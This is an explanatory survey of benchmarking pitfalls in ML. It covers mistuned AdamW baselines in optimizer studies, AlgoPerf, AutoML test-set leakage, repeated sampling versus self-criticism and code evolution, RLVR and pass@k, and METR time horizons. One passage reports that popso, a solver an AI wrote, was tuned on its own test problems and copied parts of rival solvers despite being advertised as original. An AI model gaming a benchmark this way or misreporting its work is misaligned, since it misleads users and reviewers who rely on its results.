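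In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested ten of these optimizers against AdamW. They trained models with 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters (weights) on 1, 2, 4 or 8 times the "Chinchilla" amount of text, which is about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. An earlier study had found that this amount makes the best use of a fixed amount of compute.

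The tuning had three phases:

1. For the smaller models, they changed one setting at a time, tried every value on a list and kept a new value if it lowered the final loss (the model's prediction error) by more than 0.003. They went through the settings again and again until nothing helped. For AdamW, this covered eight settings.
2. They identified the settings whose best values change with the size of the model or the amount of text, and repeated the search for those alone in six more cases.
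3. For the largest model, where such searches cost too much, they fitted a formula to the 12 earlier results and used it to predict the best settings.

They measured speed at equal quality. If an optimizer reaches some loss after D_new tokens, and AdamW would need D_AdamW tokens to reach it, then

speedup = D_AdamW / D_new

A speedup of 1.3 means that AdamW needs 30% more text. The next table compares the claims with the results.

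| Optimizer | Claimed speedup | Up to 520 million parameters | 1.2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 2 | about 1.3 | about 1.1 |
| Soap | 1.4 | about 1.3 | about 1.1 |
| Mars, Cautious AdamW | 2 | under 1.2 on average | not tested |
| Sophia | 2 | no significant speedup | not tested |

In Wen and colleagues' tests, no optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at any model size. Much of the gap between this result and earlier claims came from AdamW's learning rate. Many of the earlier papers had copied their AdamW settings from the GPT-3 recipe. For a model with 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW almost twice as fast. An optimizer no better than AdamW could therefore show a twofold speedup over this baseline, and such a result would also inflate estimates of how quickly AI algorithms improve. Soap's inventors had tuned AdamW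 separately, and their claim came closest to what Wen and colleagues measured.

Giving both optimizers the same settings does not solve the problem, because Lion, another of the ten, works best with a weight decay of about 0.6 and AdamW with about 0.1. Sophia's inventors tuned AdamW's learning rate properly, but their program did not fully shuffle the training text, which made AdamW's best learning rate much lower than usual. The result also depends on when the optimizers are compared, because researchers normally lower the learning rate towards the end of training, and the loss curves can cross several times while they do. *ARO* (2026), which proposes a new matrix optimizer, warns of a related bias: if the new optimizer starts and finishes this phase before AdamW does, it reaches a target loss early for that reason alone.

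Even the 1.1 speedup overstates the new optimizers' advantage, because it measures savings in training text, not time. Matrix optimizers do more arithmetic per step, and Wen and colleagues cite evidence that a good implementation keeps the extra time below 10%. An overhead close to 10% would use up nearly the whole gain. At 1.2 billion parameters, the lower loss also didn't improve the average score on ten standard tests, which was 67.15% with AdamW and 66.98% with Muon.

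### Did the critics mistune the new optimizers?

Wen and colleagues predicted from results on models of up to 1.2 billion parameters that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) dispute this trend in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*. They found that Muon, Soap and a related optimizer, Shampoo, gave a speedup of nearly 1.4 times over AdamW at every size from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They adjusted the learning rate and weight decay for model width, using rules derived separately for each optimizer. With the wrong rules, the speedup vanished quickly as the models grew. They suspect that badly chosen settings for large models explain most of the disagreement between studies.

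If a model's loss L falls with training compute C as L ∝ C^(−α), a small relative change in loss corresponds to a relative change in compute 1/α times as large. For language models, α may be as low as 0.05, so a loss 2% too high has the same effect as wasting about 40% of the compute. Slightly mistuning either optimizer in a comparison can therefore produce or hide the whole disputed speedup.

The original study did not rule out this objection. Wen and colleagues checked their predicted settings for the largest model with a full search only for AdamW, so the predictions for Muon and Soap could have been worse without anybody noticing. The two studies also used different text and somewhat different models, so neither result refutes the other.

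A follow-up by some of the same researchers is consistent with the objection. Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, again measured a gain of only about 10% for ordinary Muon at 1.2 billion parameters. They then replaced weight decay with Hyperball, a rule that fixes the overall size of each weight matrix and of each update. Muon with Hyperball was 20% to 30% faster than AdamW, and its lead grew with longer training. The best learning rate also changed less with model size, by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2 to 4. Muon with Hyperball still had a lower loss than AdamW at 8 billion parameters, but the researchers chose the settings for both runs by hand, so this result is weaker evidence.

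By late 2026, researchers were treating Muon as a baseline that could itself be poorly tuned. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) examines a change to Muon's weight decay. The change appeared to make training 1.52 times as efficient when both versions used the same settings, but most of this gain disappeared once each version had its own best settings. A small advantage remained in all four pairs of runs, and the share of the original gain that remained grew with model size. Predicting the best settings from smaller models instead of measuring them would have increased the loss by nearly as much as the difference between the two versions.

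Two other recent comparisons find no general winner. *Optimizers for Diffusion Models* (2026) compares seven optimizers, all tuned the same way, on four tasks for diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step. Nothing beat a well-tuned AdamW on two tasks, and the best rivals won by less than 0.3% on a third. Muon finished six to seven perplexity points ahead on the fourth. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) also measures running time. Muon led on images and AdamW on language, partly because the standard Muon program spent over half the training time on the optimizer's own calculations. That comparison did not cover large models, where this share can be much smaller.

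Unequal tuning can also put the new method at a disadvantage. The survey *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) lists nine groups of settings to tune for a strong AdamW baseline, but it also warns against reusing AdamW's settings for a new optimizer. *ARO* sets out rules for fair comparisons, but comes close to reusing settings in its larger experiments. It tunes learning rates for AdamW, then converts them for the other optimizers by matching the typical size of their updates. Qiu and colleagues consider that conversion incorrect for Muon.

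Developers of very large models have started to use Muon anyway. Moonshot used a variant of it to train Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. This shows that Muon works at that size, but nobody outside the company knows how an equally well-tuned AdamW would have done.

### AlgoPerf: tuning under fixed rules

AlgoPerf, a public benchmark for optimizers, avoids many of these arguments by fixing the rules in advance. Every entry trains the same networks on the same hardware and is scored on how long it takes to reach a target quality. In one division, entrants supply a range of settings, and the organisers run several trials with settings drawn from it. In the other, called self-tuning, entrants must use one configuration for every task, and any time spent trying settings counts toward the measured time.

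*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025) reports that five entries beat the baseline in the first competition's division with tuning, which Shampoo won. In the self-tuning division, only the winner, Schedule-Free AdamW, could compete with the baseline. This version of AdamW averages the weights over time, so it doesn't need a preset schedule for lowering the learning rate.

*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports a new round of the self-tuning division, with 13 entries and nine tasks, from translation to reconstructing medical scans. An updated Schedule-Free AdamW won again, although it reached the target on only six tasks. An entry based on AdEMAMix, which adds a slow-moving average to AdamW, came second. But it phased in that average over 500,000 steps, and the runs lasted about 8,000 to 113,000, so it was practically a well-tuned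 AdamW. The entry that actually used AdEMAMix came twelfth.

Two entries used Muon and scored 0.28 and 0.42, on a scale where 1 means the fastest time on every task. The higher-scoring entry had a more efficient program, but most of the difference came from its different settings. Muon also often narrowly missed the targets. If the organisers had made every target 12% easier, it would have moved from sixth place to first.

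Kasimbeg and colleagues also ran 100 random trials for each of four optimizers. NAdamW is a close relative of AdamW, and DiLoCo wraps a second optimizer around AdamW. A score of 2 means an optimizer reached the target in half the time limit, on average across all tasks.

| Optimizer | Number of settings tuned | Same settings for all tasks | Best settings for each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAdamW | 3 | 0.99 | 1.51 |
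| DiLoCo | 4 | 0.79 | 1.28 |
| Muon | 5 | 0.93 | 1.97 |
| AdEMAMix | 7 | 0.58 | 1.40 |

Muon was clearly the fastest when tuned for each task, but NAdamW was slightly better without per-task tuning. With five trials or fewer, DiLoCo had the best expected score, because only 1% of its trials failed badly, compared with at least 70% for the others.

### Is the same number of trials fair?

The four optimizers had the same number of trials but different numbers of settings to tune. With five values per setting, three settings have 125 combinations and seven have 78,125, so a hundred trials cover a far larger share of the first set than of the second. Kasimbeg and colleagues acknowledge this but add that users cannot avoid it either. Lucic and colleagues likewise consider it fair that methods with fewer settings have an advantage, because users face the same search.

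That is a good argument about which method to use with a given number of trials, but a weaker one about which method is better when both are tuned well. A user could also leave four of the seven settings at sensible defaults and search only the other three, and the result would then depend on how good the defaults are. Established methods benefit here because, as Dodge and colleagues point out, people who have worked with a popular model for years already know which ranges are worth searching, and nobody can measure how many trials it took them to learn this. Giving both methods the same number of trials today can therefore still favour the older one.

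Wen and colleagues chose another rule and tuned every optimizer until no single change to its settings helped. This suits their question of what each optimizer can do, but it gives more trials to optimizers with more settings. A company that can afford only one full-size run can't run any tuning trials at that size. For such a company, an optimizer is better if its settings can be predicted reliably from small models, and Hyperball's steadier learning rate could be worth more than a few per cent of speed.

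A comparison with unequal tuning budgets can still be sound if the method with less tuning wins, because more tuning would only increase its lead. AlphaZero's victory with a tenth of the time answered most complaints about its hardware for the same reason. But when the method with more tuning wins, the extra trials may be the reason. Dodge and colleagues argue that a new model has a sound claim if it beats the LSTM, which was tuned with 1,500 trials, after fewer trials of its own, but that a model that loses may only need more tuning.

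### Two failures from 2026

All of this assumes that the trials stay within their time limit and that the test set isn't used to choose settings. Zhang and Zhao (2026) report in *Winning by Peeking* that their own program, Orcetra, broke both rules. Orcetra does *AutoML*: it takes a table of data, tries different types of model and settings, and returns the best. On 513 datasets with a limit of 60 seconds each, it won 57.1% of the comparisons. The established programs AutoGluon and FLAML won 21.6% and 10.9%, and the rest were ties.

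Orcetra checked the time only before starting a new candidate and never interrupted a running one. It took a median of 120 seconds per dataset and more than 22 minutes on one, while FLAML took a median of 70 seconds and AutoGluon 62. It also scored every candidate on the test set and reported the best score, whereas the competing systems selected their models using training data and used the test set once.

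Zhang and Zhao corrected both faults, gave all three programs equal shares of the processor and repeated the test on 143 of the datasets. On those datasets, Orcetra's share of wins fell from 59.4% to 34.3%, while FLAML won 28.0% and AutoGluon 27.3%. In direct comparisons, Orcetra beat FLAML 73 to 62 and AutoGluon 68 to 62, but these margins could easily be due to chance.

Choosing on the test set did less damage than one might expect. If K equally good candidates have independent random errors with standard deviation σ, the best test score is too high by roughly

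σ × √(2 ln K)

For a typical dataset, σ was 0.56 percentage points and K was about 40, which gives an estimate of 1.5 points. The measured effect was at most 0.27 points. All candidates face the same test examples, so an easy set raises every score together without changing which candidate comes first. Even so, 0.27 points is more than Orcetra's original median lead of 0.10 over its better rival. When only the selection rule changed, selecting on the test set raised Orcetra's share of wins by 4.8 percentage points. Zhang and Zhao attribute most of the remaining drop to unequal compute. That attribution is rough, because in an earlier test with a 30-second limit, Orcetra and FLAML had nearly the same median time and Orcetra still won 78.4%.

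They nearly published another false improvement after adding a new feature to Orcetra. When they reran the 131 datasets with numerical targets, Orcetra's wins rose from 70 to 91, but its own scores had not changed on 117 of the datasets. The computer had been busier during the second run, so the competing methods, which mostly kept to their time limit, completed less computation, while Orcetra ran for longer.

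The second failure concerns integer programming, in which a solver must find the cheapest plan that satisfies linear constraints when some quantities, such as the number of trucks, must be whole numbers. In 2026, Marcin Polkowski announced popso, a solver that he had an AI write, and advertised it as solving more problems than HiGHS and SCIP, two established open-source solvers. Huiberts replied in November, in *AI-assisted Proofs Come with Additional Responsibilities*, that popso had clearly been tuned on its test problems and that this invalidated all its benchmark results.

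This kind of solver is especially easy to overtune because its running times are erratic. As Huiberts explains, a change that makes a solver 1% faster on average can make it two or three times slower on some problems and twice as fast on others. Even reordering the rows of a problem can have such effects. Somebody who tries many changes and keeps those that help on the benchmark will therefore keep many that helped only by chance. The expected-best formula applies here too, and n is large when an AI writes and tests code quickly. New problems from the same generator would not expose the overtuning, because problems of the same family share much of the variation. A fair test needs problems from families that were not used in development.

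Huiberts did not rerun the benchmark, so her criticism does not show how good popso is. The claim that popso was written from scratch is also in doubt. Benjamin Müller, who works on the rival solver COPT, pointed out that parts of the code come from the two baselines, HiGHS and SCIP, and comments in the code show that the AI used both as references.

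## Language-model search and reasoning pipelines against repeated sampling

Asking a language model a question 50 times instead of once can raise its best score, just as tuning a method 50 times instead of 5 does. The model picks each word partly at random, so it may fail a problem on one attempt and solve it on the next. Researchers have proposed many more sophisticated methods than taking the model's first answer, such as having it criticise and rewrite its work, debate with copies of itself, or improve its own programs over hundreds of rounds. Nearly all of these methods also make the model write much more text, so comparing them with a single answer mixes the effect of the method with that of the extra compute. A fairer baseline is the same model, asked the same question repeatedly until it has used the same budget.

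### Votes, checks and pass@k

Repeated sampling needs a rule for choosing among the answers. If a program can check the answers, for instance by running tests on code, the user keeps one that passes. If the answers are short, such as numbers, the user can take a *majority vote* and keep the most frequent answer.

*Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k answers is right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

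pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a pass@1 of 5% and a pass@50 of 92%. Researchers do not know p, so they generate n answers, count the c right ones and estimate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n answers. The fraction is the share of these choices that contain no right answer. If 2 of 10 answers are right, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%.

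Pass@k assumes that the right answer can be recognised among the samples. Voting doesn't require this, but it can select a common wrong answer. If 30% of a model's answers are right and 40% give the same wrong answer, 100 samples will almost certainly include the right answer, but the vote will usually return the wrong one.

### Self-criticism at equal token cost

*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) tested several popular methods against majority voting on 150 school-level word problems from GSM8K and 150 competition problems from MATH-500. It used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

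In Self-Refine, the model criticised and rewrote its answer three times. In Reflexion, the model assessed whether its answer was correct and, if not, reflected on the error and tried again. In best-of-N, the model generated eight answers and picked the best. In debate, three copies of the model read and revised each other's answers before voting.

To match budgets, Mirzaei counted every token the model generated, including criticism and discarded attempts. Mirzaei sampled 16 independent answers per question and used them to measure the accuracy of voting with 1 to 16 answers. This produced a quality-time curve with tokens in place of seconds, and Mirzaei compared each method with the point on the curve that matched its token use. On GSM8K with the smallest model, for example, debate scored 74.0% using 2,539 tokens per question, while voting with that many tokens scored 79.2%. A single answer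 scored 72.0%, so comparing debate only with a single answer would have made it look like a small gain.

The table gives each method's lead over voting in percentage points, so negative numbers mean that voting did better.

| Method | 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5B, MATH-500 | 3B, GSM8K | 3B, MATH-500 | 7B, GSM8K | 7B, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine | −6.3 | −6.3 | −4.7* | −5.1 | −3.6* | −6.3* |
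| Reflexion, forced to retry | −5.0 | −9.0* | −5.3* | −4.2 | −5.5* | −10.1* |
| Best-of-N | −7.7* | −8.1* | −4.9 | −14.1* | −2.6 | −2.4 |
| Debate | −5.2 | −5.6 | −2.3 | −2.4 | – | – |

\* statistically significant after correction for testing several methods on the same model and questions

The 36 comparisons, which include some with single answers and with a planning method, showed no significant gains over voting and ten significant losses. Only two of the ten losses remain significant under a stricter correction across all 36. The consistent direction is more convincing than any single margin, since the first three methods in the table did worse than voting in all 18 of their comparisons.

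With the smallest model, Reflexion never retried, because the model marked its first answer correct on all 300 questions. Reflexion's apparently good result therefore came from a single answer per question, which took little compute. To force retries, Mirzaei changed Reflexion's original design so that it always retries three times.

Best-of-N allows a cleaner test because a vote can use the same eight answers that the model chose from, so only the selection rule differs. Voting beat the model's choice by 8.0 and 11.3 points with the smallest model and by 5.3 and 17.3 points with the middle one. With the 7-billion-parameter model, voting led by 2.0 and 1.3 points, which could be due to chance. This larger model mostly caught up by agreeing with the vote more often. When the two disagreed on MATH-500 and exactly one was right, the model was right only a third of the time.

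These models are very small by late-2026 standards, and larger ones may evaluate their own answers better. Mirzaei also limited each reply to 1,024 tokens, which cut off some long solutions. On the 109 MATH-500 questions for which every method gave a readable answer, Best-of-N with the 7-billion-parameter model scored 2.7 points higher than voting. Self-criticism may work better on open-ended writing, which Self-Refine was largely designed for.

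### One agent or several

Multi-agent systems divide a question among several copies of a model, called agents, that pass messages to each other. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares five such designs with a single agent on questions that require combining several facts. Each system had the same maximum number of "thinking" tokens, which cover intermediate reasoning but not prompts or final answers. The figures below are accuracies averaged over four models and two sets of questions.

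| Thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential steps | Debate | Different roles | Independent answers and a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 36.3% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 38.1% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.3% | 42.0% |

A budget of 100 tokens was too small for any system to reason usefully. Above that, Tran and Kiela report that the single agent was always the best system or statistically tied with the best. It led by three points or more at 1,000 tokens, but three of the multi-agent designs had nearly caught up at 10,000. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder question set, however, debate scored 3 to 5 points above the ordinary single agent at every budget from 500 tokens up. Prompting the single agent to think longer more than halved the average gap.

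The budgets were upper limits, and the single agent often stopped early. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a limit of 1,000 tokens, it wrote about half as much reasoning as the sequential system and still answered more questions correctly.

Tran and Kiela explain the result with a theorem from information theory. Let Y be the right answer, C everything the single agent can read, and M the messages that agents write after reading C. The messages cannot contain more information about the answer than the text they came from:

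I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C)

An ideal reader would therefore do at least as well with C as with M. Real models are not ideal readers, so dividing the work might help them find what matters in a confusing text. Tran and Kiela found support for this when they replaced some of the tokens in the context with random ones. The single agent was still ahead with 30% of the tokens replaced, but the sequential system was clearly better at 70%. They did not test agents that use tools such as web search, where dividing the work may have other benefits.

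### Code evolution against the same model asked again

In *code evolution*, a language model writes programs and improves them over many rounds. It needs a starting program and a scoring program, and then repeats a cycle:

1. Choose some earlier programs, usually for a mix of high scores and variety.
2. Show them to the model and ask for a better version.
3. Run the new program, score it and store it for later rounds.

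FunSearch, which supplied the winning program on FrontierCO's hard routing set, mainly evolves single functions. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve can change larger programs, and its developers used it to improve several mathematical bounds. Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve is a similar open-source system. It keeps several separate populations of programs, often edits parts of a file instead of rewriting the whole file, and uses cheaper models for some of the work.

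One test problem is to place 26 non-overlapping circles in a square of side 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The evolved program outputs the centres and radii, and a short program checks that the circles fit, so anyone can verify the score without trusting the model.

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, used two baselines to test how much the evolutionary part of code evolution adds. The simpler one, independent sampling, asks the model for many programs and keeps the best. The other, sequential sampling, generates a batch of 20 programs. Each prompt for the next batch then shows the model three of them, chosen at random from those that ran successfully. The process restarts after ten batches. Neither baseline favours high-scoring programs when choosing what to show the model.

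They gave both baselines and ShinkaEvolve $20 per problem on nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, with models from the same Gemini 2.5 family. Six of the problems show the range of results:

| Problem | Better if | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing | higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Smallest triangle among 11 points | higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
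| Spheres touching a central one in 11 dimensions | higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Ratio of largest to smallest distance, 16 points | lower | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |

Across the nine problems, independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on 2, tied on 2 and lost on 5. Sequential sampling won on 4, tied on 2 and lost on 3. A very simple loop can therefore keep up with ShinkaEvolve at this budget, but these results don't show that asking the same question repeatedly is enough.

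Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem because running all three methods on a problem cost more than $70. A second run could change several of the close results. They adjusted ShinkaEvolve's settings because the defaults were not competitive. The baselines can test many programs at once, so they finished in 1 to 3 hours, compared with about 10 for ShinkaEvolve.

AlphaEvolve's budget is unknown and was probably much larger, so its column is not part of the matched comparison. Its results still show that $20 was sometimes far too little. In the sphere problem, none of the $20 searches got past 438 spheres, although mathematicians had already found an arrangement of 592 before AlphaEvolve reached 593.

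### Hints and formulations

The prompt is also part of what a method is given, although it adds almost no compute. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing states the best known result and suggests, among other things, circles of different sizes and particular optimisation routines. ShinkaEvolve found its best published packing in 3 of 3 runs with this prompt, and in 1 of 3 with a prompt that only described the task. This is weak evidence, because if the prompt made no difference and four of the six runs were going to succeed anyway, all three runs with the standard prompt would be among those four one time in five.

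The baselines scored lower with the hints, with independent sampling falling from 2.632 to 2.626 and sequential sampling from 2.6359 to 2.621. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that the prompt's writers added advice against mistakes they saw ShinkaEvolve make, which other methods may not make. A shared prompt can therefore favour the method it was written for, just as shared settings can favour one optimizer.

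Changing the mathematical formulation of the uncertainty inequality helped all three methods. The inequality limits how tightly a function and its Fourier transform, which describes the function as a sum of waves, can both be confined. The usual formulation builds the function from a few polynomials with adjustable coefficients. With it, AlphaEvolve and all the $20 searches improved the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then used a better formulation, found by people rather than by the search programs, that allowed more polynomials and rescaled them to avoid numerical errors. With the same $20, every method reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large.

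### Other tasks, and the danger of a noisy score

Code evolution can also design an *agent scaffold*, a program that combines several model calls to answer a question, for example by having one call solve the problem and another check the solution. Gideoni and colleagues used ShinkaEvolve, another system called ADAS, and independent sampling to design scaffolds for questions from the AIME mathematics competition. They chose scaffolds using the 2024 questions and tested them on the 2025 questions.

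When Gideoni and colleagues evaluated the scaffolds ten times instead of three, ShinkaEvolve's had a 49% chance of beating the one from independent sampling, which had appeared to win. Every automatically designed scaffold lost more than 10% in accuracy on the new questions, while simple majority votes lost about 5% and scored higher on the test than any of the designed scaffolds.

Noise explains much of this. They estimate that 60 evaluations of a typical scaffold reduce the standard deviation of its score to about 0.5 points, which implies about 2.2 points for three evaluations. The formula from the Orcetra case, σ × √(2 ln K), then gives about 6 points of false improvement from picking the best of 50 equally good scaffolds. Retesting the most promising 20% before choosing let independent sampling find a scaffold that did about as well as a vote among ten answers, but the search used far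 more compute than the vote.

On ten Kaggle competitions, in which programs make predictions from data, each method had 24 hours on one GPU. Sequential sampling beat AIDE, a system designed for such competitions, on 6 of the 10, and independent sampling beat it on 2. Both baselines needed an extra step to repair programs that crashed. On ten optimisation tasks from ALE-Bench, where each method could write 50 programs, both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on 8. ShinkaEvolve may have been at a disadvantage there, because it kept nearly all its default settings but ran without its usual models from outside the Gemini family.

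### Which parts of the search help?

Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) addressed the problem of single runs in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, using more than 3.1 million model answers. A harness is the program around the model that selects which earlier solutions the model should build on. The team took apart two harnesses, OpenEvolve (an open-source code-evolution system) and the search part of TTT-Discover, and added the components back one at a time. They tested the resulting 30 harnesses on 12 combinations of four models and three mathematical problems.

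The baseline always prompts the model to improve the best program so far, so it is not independent sampling. Within each combination, every harness received the same number of model answers per run. The baseline was run 30 or 100 times per combination, and each harness was run five times.

After correction for testing 30 harnesses, none was significantly better than the baseline across the 12 combinations. The most promising one was nearly identical to the baseline, except that it built on a randomly chosen earlier program 20% of the time. Its uncorrected p-value was 0.023, but chance alone would produce about 0.7 p-values that low among 30 useless harnesses. The full OpenEvolve versions ranked last, even though the budget favored them by equalizing the number of answers without counting the longer prompts needed to show the model extra programs.

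With only five runs per harness, a modest improvement could have gone unnoticed. Some components helped on particular problems, so Gupta and colleagues suggest choosing the harness during the search. Their best schedule starts 12 runs with different harnesses and keeps the best 5, 2 and 1 after a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through. This takes as much compute as (12 + 5 + 2 + 1) / 4 = 5 full runs. It averaged 85.75%, compared with 84.35% for five runs of the baseline. About 87% of that gain came from the triangle problem alone, and the schedule was the best of many they simulated with the same recorded runs.

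### Proofs of open problems

The complicated system fared better in a study with a larger budget and a perfect checker. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, used Lean, a language for writing proofs so that a computer can check every step. Their full agent combined a language model, an evolving population of proof attempts and AlphaProof, a system trained to prove theorems. It solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős and his collaborators.

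A basic agent tested afterwards solved all nine problems. It worked on each one in independent attempts, using Lean's error messages to correct its proofs. The full agent cost between a fifth and a half as much as the basic agent on two of the hardest problems, but about twice as much on the others. The full agent's use of evolution and AlphaProof therefore saved money only where many attempts would have failed.

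The comparison used problems chosen because the full agent had already solved them, so the basic agent could at best match it. Nobody tested whether the basic agent would have solved any of the other 344. The cost of a few hundred dollars per problem also excludes what was spent finding the problems that the agent could solve.

Tsoukalas and colleagues chose the full agent because simpler ones did poorly on competition problems when they planned the project, but language models then improved. Neither the basic agent with smaller models nor AlphaProof alone solved any of the nine problems. An elaborate search that is worth building for one generation of models can therefore be unnecessary for most problems with the next.

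### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Repeated sampling is also a baseline for training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model answers practice problems many times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful answers more likely. The trained model usually does much better than the original *base model* on its first attempt, but researchers dispute whether it can solve anything that the base model could not solve with more attempts.

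Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, giving both the same number of samples per problem (k). The trained models led when k was small, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128.

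An invented example with two problems shows how this can happen.

| Model | Chance on problem A | Chance on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 2% | 11% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training made the model much better at A, but the model lost the ability to do B. With one attempt, the trained model is four times as good as the base model, but with nine or more attempts, the base model does better.

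One objection is that the base model might reach the right number by bad reasoning. Wen, Liu and Zheng (2026) argue that reinforcement learning encourages correct reasoning and reduces such guesses, which pass@k cannot show if it checks only the final answer. Yue and colleagues had already partly addressed this by reading the solutions to the hardest GSM8K questions that each model had solved, 25 in both cases. The base model had produced at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 questions, and the trained model for 23. They found the same pattern in programming, where a wrong program rarely passes all the tests by luck. Guessing is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, although the sample of solutions was small.

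Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept the decline but dispute what it means. Training typically draws eight answers per problem. If one of the eight is right, the model's chance of solving the problem on each attempt is about 1/8, so pass@256 is already 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, or practically 100%. More training on that problem can raise pass@1 but not pass@256, and it makes the model's answers less varied. In their experiment, between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training problems, a 7-billion-parameter model's pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while its pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

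Yuan and colleagues also followed individual problems. Some that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, while a larger number stopped being solved. A falling average can therefore hide new successes. But 256 failures do not prove that the base model cannot solve a problem. A model with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt has a 77% chance of failing all 256 attempts, and then a 23% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 256 without any training. Stronger evidence comes from a second experiment, which trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts. Pass@256 then rose above the base model's on difficult test sets.

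*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests why improving existing skills can have the same effect as adding new ones. If a solution needs m steps and each succeeds with probability q, the whole solution succeeds with probability qᵐ. If training raises q from 0.5 to 0.9, the chance of completing a 30-step solution rises from about one in a billion to 4%. The base model could already find the solution in principle, but not within any realistic compute budget.

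The answer to the dispute therefore depends partly on k. Yue and colleagues chose values of k they considered practical, and within that range their finding has held up well for ordinary training. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) also concludes that such training mainly redistributes probability among answers the model could already give. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that this training changed the model's output without reshaping its internal representations of arithmetic errors. But *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites studies in which models learned to combine skills they already had. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that new abilities are most likely to appear on problems near the edge of what the base model can do.

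Yue and colleagues tested open training methods on models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and suggested that longer training or interaction with an environment might give different results. They also found that *distillation*, in which a model learns from the answers of a stronger one, did raise pass@k at large k, which is consistent with the stronger model supplying new information.

### When nothing can pick out the right answer

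A high pass@k is useful only to someone who can tell which answer is right. In the invented example, the base model solves almost every question in 256 attempts, but a user who cannot check its answers and picks one at random gets 11% of questions right. With the trained model, that user gets 45% right. Even if reinforcement learning adds no ability in Yue and colleagues' sense, it can do in advance the selection that a checker would otherwise have to do for every question.

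The same limit applies to combining systems. On Tran and Kiela's harder question set, the single agent with Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 33% of the questions correctly and the sequential system 29%. At least one of the two was right on 39%, but reaching that score by combining them would require a way to pick the correct system on each question.

Voting helps when answers can be compared, as with numbers or multiple-choice options. Two essays or summaries are almost never identical, so there is no majority to count. Mirzaei acknowledges that for such tasks the practical alternative to self-criticism is an arbitrarily chosen draft, which self-criticism may well beat. The advantage of repeated sampling in mathematics should therefore not be assumed to extend to them.

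An imperfect checker also limits what extra attempts can achieve. Suppose it accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones. If 10% of the model's answers are right, 69% of those it accepts are right. If only 1% are right, the figure falls to 17%. Generating more answers raises the chance that the checker accepts one, but it doesn't make the first accepted answer more likely to be right.

Lean can only confirm that a proof establishes the statement it was given. For two of the Erdős problems, the full agent first proved statements that used the wrong notion of density. Tsoukalas and colleagues had to correct the wording and rerun the search.

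## Trends in what AI agents can do when spending per task also changes

Forecasters often compare models released years apart. The same model can score much higher when given more compute, as repeated sampling shows. If newer models also use more compute per task, a rising trend reflects both better models and more compute. The best-known trend of this kind comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It tracks agents, which here means language models that use tools such as a command line and work through a task in many steps.

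### How METR fits a time horizon

A model's *time horizon* is the length of the tasks it completes 50% of the time, measured by how long skilled people take to do them. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, after timing people on two existing collections of tasks, RE-Bench and HCAST, and on 66 shorter tasks. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or computer security, and a program can score the results.

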